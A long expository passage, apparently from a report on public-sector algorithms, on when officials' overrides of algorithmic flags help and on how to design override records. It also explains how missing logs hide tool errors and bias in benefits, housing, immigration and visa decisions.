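The bail and prison findings apply best to public-service decisions that also depend on a forecast. A caseworker who thinks a household will return to homelessness despite its low risk score is making a forecast, much as a bail judge does, and the research is a good reason to doubt the hunch. Like Meehl's finding, the research hardly applies to an officer who is correcting a factual error.

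Officers in care services may also know more about the people they assess than judges do. A bail hearing can be very short, while a home-care assessor may spend an hour in an applicant's home and see the stairs, the empty fridge and the daughter who does the cooking. This contact makes the officer more likely to have a relevant fact that the algorithm lacks. It does not guarantee better judgement, because it also gives the officer more chances to like or dislike the applicant.

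Judges and home-care officers also face different incentives. Fear of publicity can push judges towards detention, while home-care officers are more likely to err by being too generous, which disadvantages people in the queue. This is a serious problem in housing, because a place given to one household is unavailable to the next. Any test of housing overrides therefore has to include the effect on the household that lost the place, whereas bail overrides can be tested largely one defendant at a time.

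### A limited stock of exceptions

In *Budgeting Discretion*, Pokharel, Das and Fowler (2026) treat this scarcity as the central problem and study when a caseworker with only a few overrides should use one. Their earlier work on homeless services examined which households received discretionary treatment.

In their model, two households arrive in each period and one place is available. The default policy gives it to the household that is worse off. The caseworker may override the policy and give the place to the other household, but can do so only *K* times in *T* periods. If *I* is the improvement that a household would get from the place, the gain from an override is

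Δ = max(*I*(better-off household) − *I*(worse-off household), 0)

A mother in a crisis might be worse off than a man who has just lost his job, but he might benefit more from the place. The default policy would choose her because she is worse off, and an override would choose him. When the worse-off household would also benefit more, an override gains nothing and the caseworker should keep the default.

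An override used today is unavailable tomorrow, so a positive gain is not enough to justify one. The caseworker should override only if

Δ ≥ *V*(τ − 1, *k*) − *V*(τ − 1, *k* − 1)

Here τ is the number of periods left, including the current one, *k* is the number of overrides left, and *V* is the highest total welfare the caseworker can expect from that position. The right-hand side is the value of saving one more override for later periods. It is usually high when overrides are scarce and many periods remain, and it falls to zero in the last period.

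With two periods and one override, the threshold is the average gain from a single period. In each of the following invented examples, an override helps in half of all periods and adds 6 on average when it does, so the average gain is 3. The examples differ only in how the gains vary.

| Gain when an override would help | Chance of using it in the first period | Chance of using it in the second |
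|---|---|---|
| Always 6 | 50% | 25% |
| 2 or 10, equally likely | 25% | 37.5% |
| 1 nine times in ten, otherwise 51 | 5% | 47.5% |

A caseworker whose opportunities are all similar uses the override early, because waiting is unlikely to bring a better one, while a caseworker who occasionally meets an emergency saves the override for one. Multiplying every gain in the table by ten would not change the percentages, because the threshold would also rise tenfold.

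Pokharel and colleagues prove a general version of this result. Suppose each household's improvement is *I* = *a* + *sX*, where *X* is a random quantity with a fixed distribution, *a* shifts all improvements equally and *s* scales them. The best rate of overriding then depends only on the distribution of *X*, the time left and the number of overrides left, not on *a* or *s*. A low override rate may therefore mean that caseworkers are saving overrides for rare cases in which a great deal is at stake, so it is not evidence that little is at stake.

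The model assumes that caseworkers know exactly how much each household would gain, so an override can waste a scarce opportunity but can never help the wrong household. This assumption rules out decision-makers like the bail judges who did no better than chance. The paper explains how a skilled caseworker should ration overrides, but its mathematics provides no evidence that real caseworkers have that skill.

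The evidence comes from homeless services in St. Louis between 2008 and 2014. Caseworkers placed households in either basic emergency shelter or transitional housing, which was scarcer and offered more help. They had no algorithm to override, so the researchers fitted a short decision tree to 34 facts about each household, such as age, income and number of children, and treated its prediction as the default. They counted any placement that differed from the prediction as an "override".

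On this definition, caseworkers overrode 21.3 per cent of placements. The rate was 23.4 per cent with the simplest such tree the researchers tried, 19.7 per cent with the most complex, and 18.8 per cent with a much more flexible model. Some of these overrides must be cases where the tree mispredicted what caseworkers normally did, and no surviving record can show how many.

Households moved up to transitional housing had higher estimated gains from the change than almost all of 1,000 randomly drawn groups with the same predicted placement. Households moved down to shelter showed no clear difference in estimated gains. Both groups were less vulnerable than the random groups. This is encouraging evidence for the upward moves, but the gains are estimates because nobody could observe the same household's outcomes in both kinds of accommodation.

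Whether an override corrects an error or adds one depends on the programme's goal. If the law says that housing must go to the most vulnerable household, a caseworker who overrides a correct flag to house someone likely to benefit more has added an error. If the programme aims to keep as many people as possible in stable housing, the same override may be a correction.

The placements also changed with the supply of beds. When more people had left transitional housing in the previous week, caseworkers were less likely to move households down to shelter, and a typical increase of about four departures was associated with 19 per cent lower odds of such a move. When more people had left shelters, downward moves became more common and upward moves less common. Two similar households could therefore get different treatment because they arrived in different weeks.

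This fits the model, but Pokharel and colleagues acknowledge that it also fits the simpler idea that caseworkers use whatever space they have. The results for downward moves are also less stable than those for upward moves. When the researchers used totals for the previous calendar week instead of the preceding seven days, the link between departures and downward moves was no longer statistically significant.

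The timing of overrides is weaker evidence still. The odds of an override were 24 per cent higher on Mondays than from Tuesday to Friday, and they were lower in November, December and June than in October, when the federal financial year begins. The paper compares this with the early spending that the model predicts when gains are similar. But households with more complicated problems may wait over the weekend for a Monday decision. The override rate also did not fall steadily over the year, since the rate in September, the last month of the financial year, was statistically indistinguishable from October's.

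### When an override is likely to help

To correct an error, an override needs to rest on *private information*, a relevant fact that the officer has and the algorithm lacks. Allegheny's screeners had the call and the correct family history, and the better bail judges also seem to have used facts outside the algorithm's data. Both cases resemble Meehl's broken-leg example. The bail study also gives reason for caution, because a shocking detail can seem like private information even if it predicts nothing or the algorithm has already accounted for it.

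More powerful software will not necessarily remove the need for such information. *The Promises and Perils of using LLMs for Effective Public Services* (Moon, Tamura and colleagues, 2026) tested language models on case notes at a Canadian child-welfare agency. The models could help workers follow a family's progress towards agreed goals, but missed developments that took social-work training to recognise. The study did not test overrides, and one of its models, Llama 3.1, is now old. However, some facts are never recorded in the notes, so even a newer model could not find them there.

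*Feedback on outcomes* should help officers learn which hunches to trust. Nobody told Allegheny's screeners what happened to the families they screened in or out, but they could still catch the software's fault by comparing the score with the records in front of them. Feedback probably matters more for forecasts. Judges get it only on the defendants they release, so they may learn to detain too many people. A home-care agency may have the opposite problem, since it hears mainly from applicants who got too little. None of these studies gave feedback to some officials and withheld it from others, so its effect on overrides remains a plausible guess.

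The direction of an override matters because the same officials can be good at correcting one kind of error and poor at correcting the other. Across most of the range, Allegheny's screeners noticed scores that were too low, but they clearly noticed scores that were too high only near the top. In St. Louis, the case for upward overrides is stronger than the case for downward ones. A single success rate for all overrides would hide such differences. Direction also affects what an agency can learn. If Mrs Doyle's officer raises her to Level 3, the agency can visit in six months and see whether she uses the hours. But if an officer overrides a flag to refuse someone care, the agency usually closes the file and doesn't find out whether the refusal was right.

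## What an override record holds and what asking for reasons does

An *override log* is the set of records showing each flag, the officer's response and any reasons. People usually open it months after a decision, because an applicant has appealed, an auditor has picked the case or somebody has found a fault in the software. By then the officer may have left or forgotten the case, so reviewers depend on the log.

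### The fields of a usable record

| Field | Question it answers later |
|---|---|
| Case | Whose application was it? |
| Time | What could the officer have known by then, and how long did the decision take? |
| System version | Who else went through the same version of the software? |
| Inputs as they stood | Did the flag follow from the answers, and did anyone change them first? |
| Flag | What did the algorithm recommend? |
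| What the officer saw | Could the officer have spotted an error? |
| Officer and authority | Who decided, and did that person have the power to? |
| Decision | How far did the result depart from the flag, and in which direction? |
| Reason | Why did the officer decide this way, and do the rules allow that ground? |
| Evidence relied on | Is the reason true? |
| Approval | Who else agreed or refused, and why? |
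| Notice to the applicant | What did the applicant know when deciding whether to appeal? |
| Later appeal result | Did the decision stand and, if not, what was wrong with it? |

Software can fill in ten of the thirteen fields. The officer supplies the reason and the evidence, and the appeal result arrives later, if at all.

The software has to save the inputs as they were when it made its recommendation, because later updates can overwrite them. Suppose Mrs Doyle's daughter leaves and somebody deletes her from the carer field. A reviewer who reruns the algorithm on the current form might get Level 3 and conclude that the software had originally recommended it. Running the old answers through a newer version of the software could mislead the reviewer in the same way, so the record must also include the version used.

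The officer may also have seen a different output from the one the algorithm should have produced. De-Arteaga and colleagues could measure how Allegheny County's screeners handled faulty scores because they had both the displayed scores and the correct ones. If the county had kept only the correct scores, decisions that were sensible given the displayed scores would have looked strange.

A British border system shows why an override record needs a field identifying the case. In October 2024 the Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, introduced new watchlist software for border checks. Staff could no longer correct wrong records themselves and had no dedicated way to report them. They were also told to leave personal information out of any report, which made it virtually impossible to identify whose record was wrong, according to *Home Office reprimanded after personal information failings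 at UK border*, published by the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which regulates data protection and freedom of information in Britain. The Home Office opened a temporary reporting system in October 2025, and by March 2026 staff had used it to raise more than 6,500 incidents. A border watchlist is not a benefit system, and reporting a wrong record is not the same as overriding a flag, but it would have been a serious mistake to treat the earlier lack of reports as a sign of accurate data.

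When a log is incomplete, someone has to reconstruct the decision. *A Neuro-Symbolic Framework for Accountability in Public-Sector AI* (Sunny, 2025) describes appeals against automated benefit decisions in which administrators work from partial data logs or audit trails that the software vendor controls. An agency that buys its software therefore needs a contract that gives it the log in a form it can read.

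### Why accepted flags belong in the log

A log needs to record the flags that officers followed as well as those they overrode for anyone to calculate an override rate from it. If a log contains only 60 overrides, officers might have seen 600 flags or 60,000.

Records of accepted flags also let a reviewer check whether the agency treats similar applicants alike. Suppose 30 of the 60 overrides raised an award because a carer was about to leave. The reviewer needs to compare them with cases where a carer was about to leave but the officer accepted the flag, and a log of overrides alone omits those cases.

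If the recorded times show that an officer accepted 40 recommendations within three seconds of seeing each one, the officer probably wasn't checking them at that point. If the saved inputs show that someone changed an answer twice and accepted the third result, a reviewer knows to check for input adjustment.

A basic record of an acceptance omits facts that the form has no field for, which is a serious gap. Mrs Doyle's form had no field for her daughter's departure, so a search of saved answers would never find other applicants in her position. The agency would learn about them only if officers sometimes wrote down what they had considered before accepting a flag.

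### Mrs Doyle's override, recorded well and badly

Suppose that Mrs Doyle's officer had overridden the flag and the delegate had agreed. The agency might hold either of these records.

| Field | Useful record | Useless record |
|---|---|---|
| Case | D-20417 | D-20417 |
| Time | Flag at 14:12 on 3 March, override at 14:31 | 3 March |
| System version | Version 4.2 | Blank |
| Inputs as they stood | Saved copy of the form, listing the daughter as carer | Latest form only |
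| Flag | Level 2, six hours | Blank |
| What the officer saw | "Level 2", with no explanation | Blank |
| Officer and authority | Assessor 118, who may propose any level | Assessor 118 |
| Decision | Level 3, ten hours | Level 3 |
| Reason | "Daughter cooks and helps with bathing. She moves abroad on 7 April and nobody will replace her. Support must cover needs over the coming year. The form has no field for this." | "Clinical judgement" |
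| Evidence relied on | Daughter's account at the visit, letter from her new employer | Blank |
| Approval | Delegate 9 agreed on 4 March after reading the letter | "Approved" |
| Notice to the applicant | Letter of 5 March with level, reason and appeal deadline | Standard letter |
| Later appeal result | No appeal by the deadline | Blank |

The useful reason takes only four short sentences to give a fact, a date, the rule that makes the fact relevant and an explanation of why the algorithm missed it. A reviewer can check the override because each of these is specific enough that it could be shown to be wrong. For example, the employer might say that the job starts next year, or a lawyer might read the rule differently.

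By writing "clinical judgement", the officer named the kind of authority they were relying on but gave no reason. The phrase would fit an increase or a cut, for Mrs Doyle or anyone else, and nothing we could learn about her would show it to be false. The officer may still have been sincere, listened to the daughter, thought hard and reached the right answer.

A one-sentence record would also have been useful for the original decision, in which the officer accepted Level 2. The officer could have written, "Daughter leaves in five weeks, but I thought we could count only current needs." The reviewer on appeal would then have known that the officer had considered the move and misunderstood the rule.

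### What agencies already ask for

Agencies required officers to explain their decisions long before algorithms became a concern. Services Australia's *Recording reasons for decisions* lists six principles for making a decision, from identifying the issues to telling the customer. One is to document the decision so that staff can explain it if anyone challenges it. Officers must write a note with all the reasons for any decision the agency classes as significant. For most straightforward decisions, they only have to note the conversation with the customer or the reason for the change.

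Quality checkers enforce this standard. In checks before a decision takes effect, they release a decision with an incomplete explanation if they can tell that the result is correct, and they give the officer feedback. They send the decision back if the missing information leaves them unable to tell whether the right person is getting the right payment, at the right rate and from the right date. This is a sensible use of limited time because it stops decisions that nobody can verify. However, some correct decisions go out with incomplete reasons, so a later study of why officers decide as they do will have gaps.

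Services Australia doesn't require such a note when the software grants a payment automatically, because it considers the information already in the system sufficient. That is reasonable if the system keeps the inputs and rules used for the decision. If it keeps only current data, the information may be gone by the time somebody asks for it.

A Californian county's handbook, *Case Documentation*, requires eligibility workers using the CalSAWS software to document and explain the reason for every "bottom line override", a name that suggests changing the final result instead of the facts behind it. They must also record any benefits they issue outside the normal authorisation process and any claim they create in connection with the override. The handbook says this is particularly important for an audit trail. CalSAWS sometimes adds its own comments about automated changes, but these cannot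 replace the worker's explanation because they do not give the basis for an eligibility decision.

The county also wants workers to stick to facts. They must never criticise a client or write about their feelings towards one, and clients have the right to read almost everything in their file. Besides keeping notes polite, this rule makes reasons easier to check. Mrs Doyle could confirm or dispute "she said that she walks to the shop every day", but "she seemed to be exaggerating" is hard to check. The handbook also keeps supervisors' evaluations of casework out of the case journal. That protects staff, but if a supervisor blocks an override because the worker's reasoning was poor, the explanation may be recorded where an appeal reviewer never looks.

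Handbooks show what managers want staff to write. Only a sample of real files can show whether they write it.

### Reason codes and free text

A *reason code* is a reason that the officer picks from a fixed list. A *free-text reason* is one that the officer writes.

Codes are easy to count. If 90 of 600 overrides carry the code "carer leaving", the designers know that the form needs another field. To learn this from free text, somebody has to read 600 notes and recognise that "daughter emigrating" and "main support ends in April" describe the same problem. But a list of codes includes only the reasons its writer thought of, and a code like "carer leaving" leaves out who is leaving, when, and how the officer knows.

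The design of the menu can also affect which reasons officers record. A busy officer can leave a preselected reason in place or, if there isn't one, may choose the first option that looks acceptable. The counts for each reason then partly reflect the order of the list.

Most lists of override reasons end with "other". When a third of overrides fall under "other", the list may lack a common reason, or officers may be choosing "other" to avoid thinking about the listed reasons. An agency can require an explanation with "other", but this encourages officers to pick a listed reason that nearly fits to avoid typing. The agency would then see fewer entries under "other" and might wrongly conclude that its list had improved.

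The best measurements of how people use such lists come from medicine. When a doctor prescribes a drug electronically, the software may warn that the patient is allergic to it or takes another drug that interacts with it. The doctor can override the warning and often has to choose a reason. A review of earlier studies, *Overriding of Drug Safety Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (van der Sijs and colleagues, 2006), found that clinicians overrode between 49 and 96 per cent of alerts. Drug alerts are only an analogue for benefit decisions, since a doctor may see many alerts in a day, most of them about risks the doctor already knows, while Mrs Doyle's officer sees one recommendation per applicant. But researchers can compare a doctor's stated reason with the patient's medical record, and they can rarely make a similar check with benefits.

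Wright and colleagues (2019), in *Structured Override Reasons for Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts in Electronic Health Records*, collected lists of override reasons from ten American sites. One site offered three reasons and another offered 100. The lists contained 177 different reasons, some of them irrelevant to drug interactions, but three categories made up 78 per cent of overrides: the clinician would monitor the patient or take precautions, the interaction was not clinically significant, or the benefit outweighed the risk. A longer list therefore does not guarantee more informative answers. The claims that a risk is insignificant or worth taking are also conclusions, much like "clinical judgement", and a reader would still want to know their basis.

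An override reason is easier to check when it promises an action, such as monitoring the patient. In *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* (2013), Slight and colleagues examined 496 overrides by 62 clinicians who overrode alerts especially often. They judged 68 per cent of the overrides appropriate. In 121 of these, the clinician's chosen reason was that they would monitor the patient as recommended, but the medical records showed that they had done so in only 43. These clinicians may be less careful than others, but the result shows that coded reasons can include many statements that nobody acted on.

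Override records can also reveal faults in the warnings. *Overrides of Medication-Related Clinical Decision Support Alerts in Outpatients* (Nanji and colleagues, 2014) found that 53 per cent of overrides were appropriate. The figure was 92 per cent for allergy warnings and 12 per cent for warnings about patients with kidney problems. The hospitals had good reason to improve the allergy warnings and worry about doctors who ignored the kidney warnings. Reason codes alone would not have shown which overrides were appropriate, so the researchers had to read the records.

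A benefit agency could reasonably combine the methods. The officer would choose a reason code from a short list and, whichever code they picked, write one sentence giving the fact behind the choice. The agency could count the codes, read a sample of the sentences to check whether the codes fitted, and add a new code when the same fact kept appearing under "other".

### Why the officer should write the reason at the time

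People can give confident explanations for choices they never made. In *Failure to Detect Mismatches Between Intention and Outcome in a Simple Decision Task* (2005), Johansson, Hall and colleagues showed people pairs of photographs and asked which face was more attractive. The researchers sometimes used sleight of hand to give them the face they had rejected, then asked them to explain their choice. Participants noticed at most about a quarter of the switches, and many described what they liked about the wrong face. A fluent explanation written months later is therefore weak evidence of what an officer thought, even if officers remember serious decisions, such as setting someone's hours of care, better than people remember choosing between strangers' faces.

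What an officer learns later also changes their account. Once Mrs Doyle has appealed, her officer knows that the daughter's move is important and may sincerely believe that it seemed important all along. The officer may also have a reputation to protect. The reviewers of Australia's unlawful payment cancellations had an even harder task because nobody had made the decisions they were trying to reconstruct.

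The person who decides should write the reason because nobody else knows what that person noticed or ignored. A supervisor who writes it for the officer can make the decision sound better without knowing why the officer made it. If an officer proposes an override and a delegate approves it, each should explain their own part. The delegate should record what they checked, as in "approved after reading the employer's letter," because "approved" alone shows a reviewer only that the delegate clicked a button.

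Late corrections are sometimes necessary. Services Australia returns some poorly documented decisions to the officer who made them, so the explanation, though late, comes from the person who decided. The software should save the late explanation with its own date and leave the original entry unchanged. Readers can then give less weight to a reason that was added only after a checker objected.

A reason written promptly can still be dishonest. An officer who liked Mrs Doyle could raise her to Level 3 and cite the daughter's move. The record would not show the motive, but it would contain a claim about the daughter that somebody could check. If the claim was true and relevant under the rules, the award would be right whatever the officer felt.

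### A British tool that asks for reasons in one direction

The Home Office uses software called Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases (IPIC) to recommend which migrants' cases staff should consider for a particular action. It applies fixed rules to immigration records and returns a list in order of priority. Its flags therefore mainly concern the order of cases, and the Home Office says the software does not recommend whether to grant or refuse an application.

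Privacy International's *Automating the hostile environment* describes internal documents that the campaign group obtained after a year of freedom-of-information requests. The group objected that officials have to explain why they reject a recommendation but not why they accept one, and said that they have longer to change a rejection than an acceptance. It asked what would stop officials with demanding targets and a backlog of cases from approving recommendations without looking at them critically.

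*IPIC* (2023), the Home Office's training guide for users in its Reporting and Offender Management teams, confirms that staff must give a reason to reject a recommendation but not to accept one. They must look at the person's details in both IPIC and the main casework systems, then accept the recommendation, reject it or put it on hold. To accept, they select "accept" and confirm. To reject, they must tick at least one reason from a list. If no reason fits, they select "reason not listed" and explain. The screen also has a box for further detail, labelled optional, though the guide calls adding detail desirable whatever reason the officer has ticked.

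Privacy International was therefore right that officials must give a reason only when they reject, though "explain" slightly overstates this, because they can tick a listed reason if one fits. Its claim that accepting is much less work is harder to confirm. An official who accepts still has to book the action in the casework system, while one who rejects has to confirm that the system contains any updates. Accepting might take longer overall, even though it requires no reason. Officials could have a motive to reject if they want to finish quickly, or to accept if they fear having to defend a decision.

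In a freedom-of-information dispute about the tool, the Home Office said that it encouraged staff to reject inappropriate recommendations, set no targets for acceptances or rejections, and required a person to review every recommendation (ICO, *Freedom of Information Act 2000 (FOIA) Decision notice*, 2024). It also said that accepting a recommendation does not trigger the action, which staff must enter elsewhere. Each year it checks a random sample of data from its rules.

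The ICO accepted this account of how the tool works. But it was deciding whether the Home Office could withhold parts of the documents, so it did not need to test whether officials reviewed recommendations carefully. The absence of acceptance targets also doesn't fully answer Privacy International, since officials may rush simply because they have too many cases. The most useful evidence would be the share of recommendations that staff reject, together with an independent check of some they accept. Neither side provided this evidence in the exchange.

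Computer Weekly reported that Privacy International complained to the ICO on 18 August 2025 about IPIC and a second tool used in electronic monitoring, in a 94-page submission arguing that the Home Office was breaking privacy law. After another campaign group criticised its use of AI in immigration, the Home Office replied that AI did not replace human decisions, according to UA.News' *ORG says AI is being secretly used by the UK Home Office*. For IPIC, the reply is true in the sense that a person has to click, but a log without reasons for acceptance can't show whether the click reflects a judgement.

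### What having to justify a choice does

Asking for reasons can change decisions. *Effect of Behavioral Interventions on Inappropriate Antibiotic Prescribing Among Primary Care Practices* (Meeker et al., 2016) reports an 18-month randomised trial with 248 clinicians at 47 American practices. The trial covered visits for conditions such as influenza and acute bronchitis, for which antibiotics usually don't help. In some practices, a clinician who tried to prescribe an antibiotic had to type a justification, which colleagues could see in the patient's record. If the clinician left the box empty, the record showed that there was no justification. The request disappeared if the clinician cancelled the prescription.

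In the practices that asked for justifications, the prescribing rate fell from 23.2 to 5.2 per cent. It also fell in the control practices, from 24.1 to 13.1 per cent, perhaps because the clinicians knew researchers were watching them. Asking for justifications therefore accounts for an extra fall of about seven percentage points. The researchers counted only visits with certain recorded diagnoses, so a clinician could have kept a prescription out of the figures by recording a condition that does call for antibiotics. This would be the medical equivalent of input adjustment and could make the effect look larger than it was.

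The effect weakened when the requests stopped. Linder and colleagues (2017) followed the practices for another year and found that prescribing rose from about 6 to 10 per cent among clinicians who had been giving justifications, but kept falling in the control practices. The clinicians seem to have responded to the prompt more than they changed their habits.

The trial is good reason to expect that officers who must justify overrides will make fewer of them, although the doctors in it were not disagreeing with an algorithm's recommendation. Whether fewer overrides would be an improvement depends on whether the overrides were warranted. Nearly all the antibiotics in the trial were inappropriate, so prescribing fewer of them improved treatment, but an override may be the only way for Mrs Doyle to get enough care.

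The officer in the earlier example made 30 good overrides and 20 bad ones, which cut the errors among 1,000 flags from 100 to 90. If a request for reasons discourages half of the good overrides and half of the bad ones, 95 errors remain, five more than without the request. If it discourages ten of the bad ones and only five of the good ones, 85 remain. The request might well discourage more bad overrides than good ones, because an officer who has a letter from the daughter's employer can cite it, while an officer with a vague feeling has nothing to write. But an officer who has a good reason and no time to write it down may also give up on the override. The antibiotics trial cannot show how these effects would balance in a benefits office.

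Skitka, Mosier and Burdick tested accountability with automated advice in *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000). Students carried out a simulated flying task with an automated aid that sometimes made mistakes. Those whom the researchers made accountable for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions missed fewer problems that the aid had failed to report and were less likely to follow its wrong instructions. Students who were accountable for other things, such as how quickly they responded, did not show the same benefit.

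*Automation Bias* (Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, 1998) reports an earlier experiment with 25 professional pilots. Telling pilots they were accountable made no difference, but those who already felt accountable for how they used the automation checked it more and made fewer errors. With so few pilots, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect. The pilots who felt accountable may also have been more careful to begin with. Still, experienced officers may respond less than students do to being told again that their decisions matter.

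In *Accounting for the Effects of Accountability*, Lerner and Tetlock (1999) reviewed the wider research and found that only some kinds of accountability make people think more carefully. Accountability helps most when people know before they form a view that they will have to explain it, and don't know what their audience wants to hear. People tend to give the answer their audience prefers if they know what it is, and to defend what they did if they have already committed themselves.

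If an agency asks for reasons only when officers override the algorithm, they can easily infer that it prefers them to accept the algorithm's result. The inference is stronger if override reasons go to contract managers, as Australia's health department planned for the Integrated Assessment Tool. Officers may then put more effort into avoiding a conversation with a supervisor than into finding the right level.

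### Asking for reasons to accept

One remedy is to require a reason for every decision, whether or not it agrees with the flag. Officers could no longer avoid writing by accepting the flag, and the log would contain facts like the daughter's departure even when officers thought they didn't matter. This would take much more time. If officers see 1,000 flags, override 50 and need two minutes to write each reason, the override reasons take 100 minutes. Reasons for the other 950 decisions would add almost 32 hours.

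Much of that time would be wasted, because most acceptances are routine. Officers asked to explain them again and again will probably paste in "meets criteria for this level", and might then do the same when a case is difficult. Requiring reasons for acceptances as well as overrides makes more sense for a small number of serious decisions, such as accepting a recommendation to end someone's care altogether.

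The agency could instead ask for reasons in a random sample of acceptances. Fifty would take another 100 minutes. The software should select each case after the officer has clicked "accept", because officers who knew in advance would take special care over the sampled cases, and the sample would make the other acceptances look better than they were. The agency should still tell officers that any acceptance might lead to a request, because accountability works best when people expect it before they decide. The officer would be explaining a decision made only a few seconds earlier. They should be free to change it, and the log should show both decisions.

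Sampling helps find out why officers accept flags, but it does little to make accepting and overriding equally easy. If officers must explain 50 of every 950 acceptances, and each explanation takes two minutes, they spend about six seconds per acceptance on average, compared with two minutes per override, so an officer who cares only about time would still accept.

A more precise remedy builds on having officers record a preliminary decision before they see the flag. The software would require a reason only when the flag differed from that decision, whichever one the officer then chose. Mrs Doyle's officer would have to write a sentence whether the final choice was Level 2 or Level 3. Accepting the flag would therefore save no effort when the officer had doubts, and the many cases where officer and algorithm agreed from the start would need no explanation.

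Officers could defeat this method by learning to guess the algorithm's recommendation and entering it first. Giving a preliminary decision also takes time in every case, although the caseworkers in Fribourg managed it. An agency could try the method in some offices and ask for override reasons alone in others, then have independent reviewers check a sample of acceptances and overrides from both. If the preliminary decisions matched the flags more often as officers gained experience, the agency would have to work out whether officers were learning from the algorithm or avoiding the extra sentence.

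## How unrecorded overrides hide error and bias

An agency that keeps its final decisions but not the algorithm's flags can still have independent reviewers check how many of those decisions were wrong. But it cannot find out how many mistakes the algorithm made, how many of them officers corrected, or for which applicants.

### Two tools with the same results

Suppose a tool flags 1,000 applications for refusal, and 300 of the flags are wrong because the applicants qualify. Officers overturn 200 flags, of which 180 were wrong and 20 were right. The agency refuses the other 800 people, 120 of them wrongly. Reviewers who checked every refusal would find an error rate of 15 per cent, half the tool's rate of 30 per cent.

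Let *e* be the share of flags that are wrong, *h* the share of wrong flags that officers overturn, and *f* the share of right flags that they overturn. (The earlier formula for the override rate used *c* and *m* for *h* and *f*.) Then

final error = *e*(1 − *h*) / [*e*(1 − *h*) + (1 − *e*)(1 − *f*)]

The numerator is the share of flags that are wrong and that officers leave in place, and the denominator adds the share that are right and that they leave in place. With *e* at 0.30, *h* at 180/300 or 0.60, and *f* at 20/700 or about 0.03, the numerator is 0.12 and the denominator is 0.80, so 0.15 of the flags left in place are wrong.

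Suppose a second agency has a better tool. It flags 800 applications, 120 of them wrongly, and officers overturn none. With *h* and *f* both zero, the final error rate is *e*, which is also 15 per cent. Each agency has 800 refusals on file, 120 of them wrong, so nobody could tell from the refusals alone which tool was better. A tool that was wrong half the time would produce the same rate if officers overturned about 82 per cent of its wrong flags and none of its correct ones.

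Dividing wrong refusals by right ones shows why:

wrong refusals / right refusals = [*e* / (1 − *e*)] × [(1 − *h*) / (1 − *f*)]

The first bracket depends only on the tool, and the second depends only on the officers. Reviewers who check refusals can calculate the product of the two brackets, but not the value of either one.

The difference matters when an agency changes how it works. If caseloads double and officers stop checking, the first agency's error rate rises to 30 per cent, while the second's stays at 15. A manager at the first agency who saw only the 15 per cent might well decide that the tool no longer needed checking. Any agency that withdraws an override, as Australia's health department did for home care, runs the same risk.

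The 15 per cent also excludes the 20 people who received the benefit without qualifying, because they were not refused. With them included, the first agency made 140 wrong decisions on its 1,000 flagged applications.

### Bias from officers and bias from the tool

Now divide the 1,000 applications equally between urban and rural applicants. The table shows two ways in which the same totals could arise.

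| | Urban, fair tool | Rural, fair tool | Urban, biased tool | Rural, biased tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flags for refusal | 500 | 500 | 500 | 500 |
| Wrong flags | 150 | 150 | 100 | 200 |
| Wrong flags overturned | 130 | 50 | 31 | 149 |
| Right flags overturned | 10 | 10 | 9 | 11 |
| Final refusals | 360 | 440 | 460 | 340 |
| Wrong refusals | 20 | 100 | 69 | 51 |
| Final error | 5.6% | 22.7% | 15% | 15% |

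With the fair tool, 30 per cent of flags are wrong in both groups, but a refused rural applicant is about four times as likely as a refused urban one to have qualified. This can happen even if officers don't dislike rural people, because urban applicants may be able to bring a missing payslip to the office the same afternoon, while rural applicants have to post it. An investigator who saw only the refusals could easily wrongly blame the tool, and the agency might spend a year rebuilding it.

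An override log would show that officers overturned 28 per cent of urban flags and 12 per cent of rural ones. This would not prove that the officers caused the disparity, because they would also override rural flags less often if the tool made fewer mistakes about rural applicants. The log would preserve the flags needed to investigate the cause, but someone would still have to check a sample from both groups, including flags that officers accepted.

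With the biased tool, an investigator who compared the final error rates would find no disparity between rural and urban applicants. The tool is wrong about 40 per cent of rural applicants and 20 per cent of urban ones, but officers correct so many more rural cases that the final rates are equal. Rural applicants may still wait longer, since 160 of them need an officer to overturn a flag, compared with 40 urban applicants. If officers stopped making corrections, the refusals would reflect the tool's full bias.

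Something similar may have happened in Allegheny County, where screeners' decisions showed a smaller racial gap than the tool alone would have produced. Researchers could make that comparison because the county had kept the scores.

### Retraining on final decisions

Developers update a statistical tool by fitting it to recent cases. Each case needs a label that gives the right answer, and the agency's final decision is usually the easiest label to get. But final decisions include officers' mistakes and the wrong flags officers accepted.

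In the example, the final decisions differ from the tool's recommendations in the 200 cases where officers overturned them. Developers who tested the tool against those decisions would therefore measure an error rate of 20 per cent, which is the override rate. They would count the 120 wrong flags that officers accepted as successes for the tool, and the 20 right flags that officers overturned as failures. If officers had been too busy to overturn any flags, the measured error rate would have been zero.

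Retraining on these decisions could still improve the tool. A new version that copied them exactly would be wrong in 15 per cent of its recommended refusals, down from 30, because it would have learned from 180 good corrections. But if officers had mostly corrected urban flags, the new version would also copy that bias, with its error rates of 5.6 and 22.7 per cent, as long as the data contained a postcode or something closely related to one. Officers would probably override fewer of the new flags, since these would match what they usually decided, and managers might take the falling override rate as proof that retraining had worked.

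Corrections based on facts outside the data create a different problem. If Mrs Doyle's officer raises her to Level 3 because her daughter is leaving, the training data will show a woman with a helpful daughter receiving more care than similar women. The new version might learn that having a carer increases a person's needs. If the officer records the reason, developers can exclude the case or add the missing field.

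### Canada's visa triage

Immigration, Refugees and Citizenship Canada (IRCC) uses officers' past decisions to develop some of its tools. According to IRCC's *Advanced analytics and automation for processing applications*, machine learning can search earlier applications to estimate how likely an officer would be to approve a similar one. IRCC's *Artificial Intelligence Strategy* reports that the department's automation has assessed more than 7 million applications.

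For visitor visas from overseas, the software picks out routine applications and approves their *eligibility*, meaning that the applicant meets the conditions for the visa. An officer then checks for security and criminal concerns, can overturn the software's approval, and makes the final decision. Officers fully review the other applications. IRCC's tools do not refuse anyone or recommend refusal, but a tool that had learned from unfair refusals would send more people like those refused for a full review, in which an officer might refuse them.

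Results can be unequal even when officers are equally accurate for every nationality. Suppose 1,000 eligible people apply from each of two countries, and the software approves 900 from the first and 500 from the second. Officers review the rest and wrongly refuse 5 per cent of those from each country, which is five people from the first and 25 from the second. An auditor who examined only the officers' reviews would find them equally accurate for both nationalities. To find the cause of the difference, the auditor would need to know which applications the software had approved.

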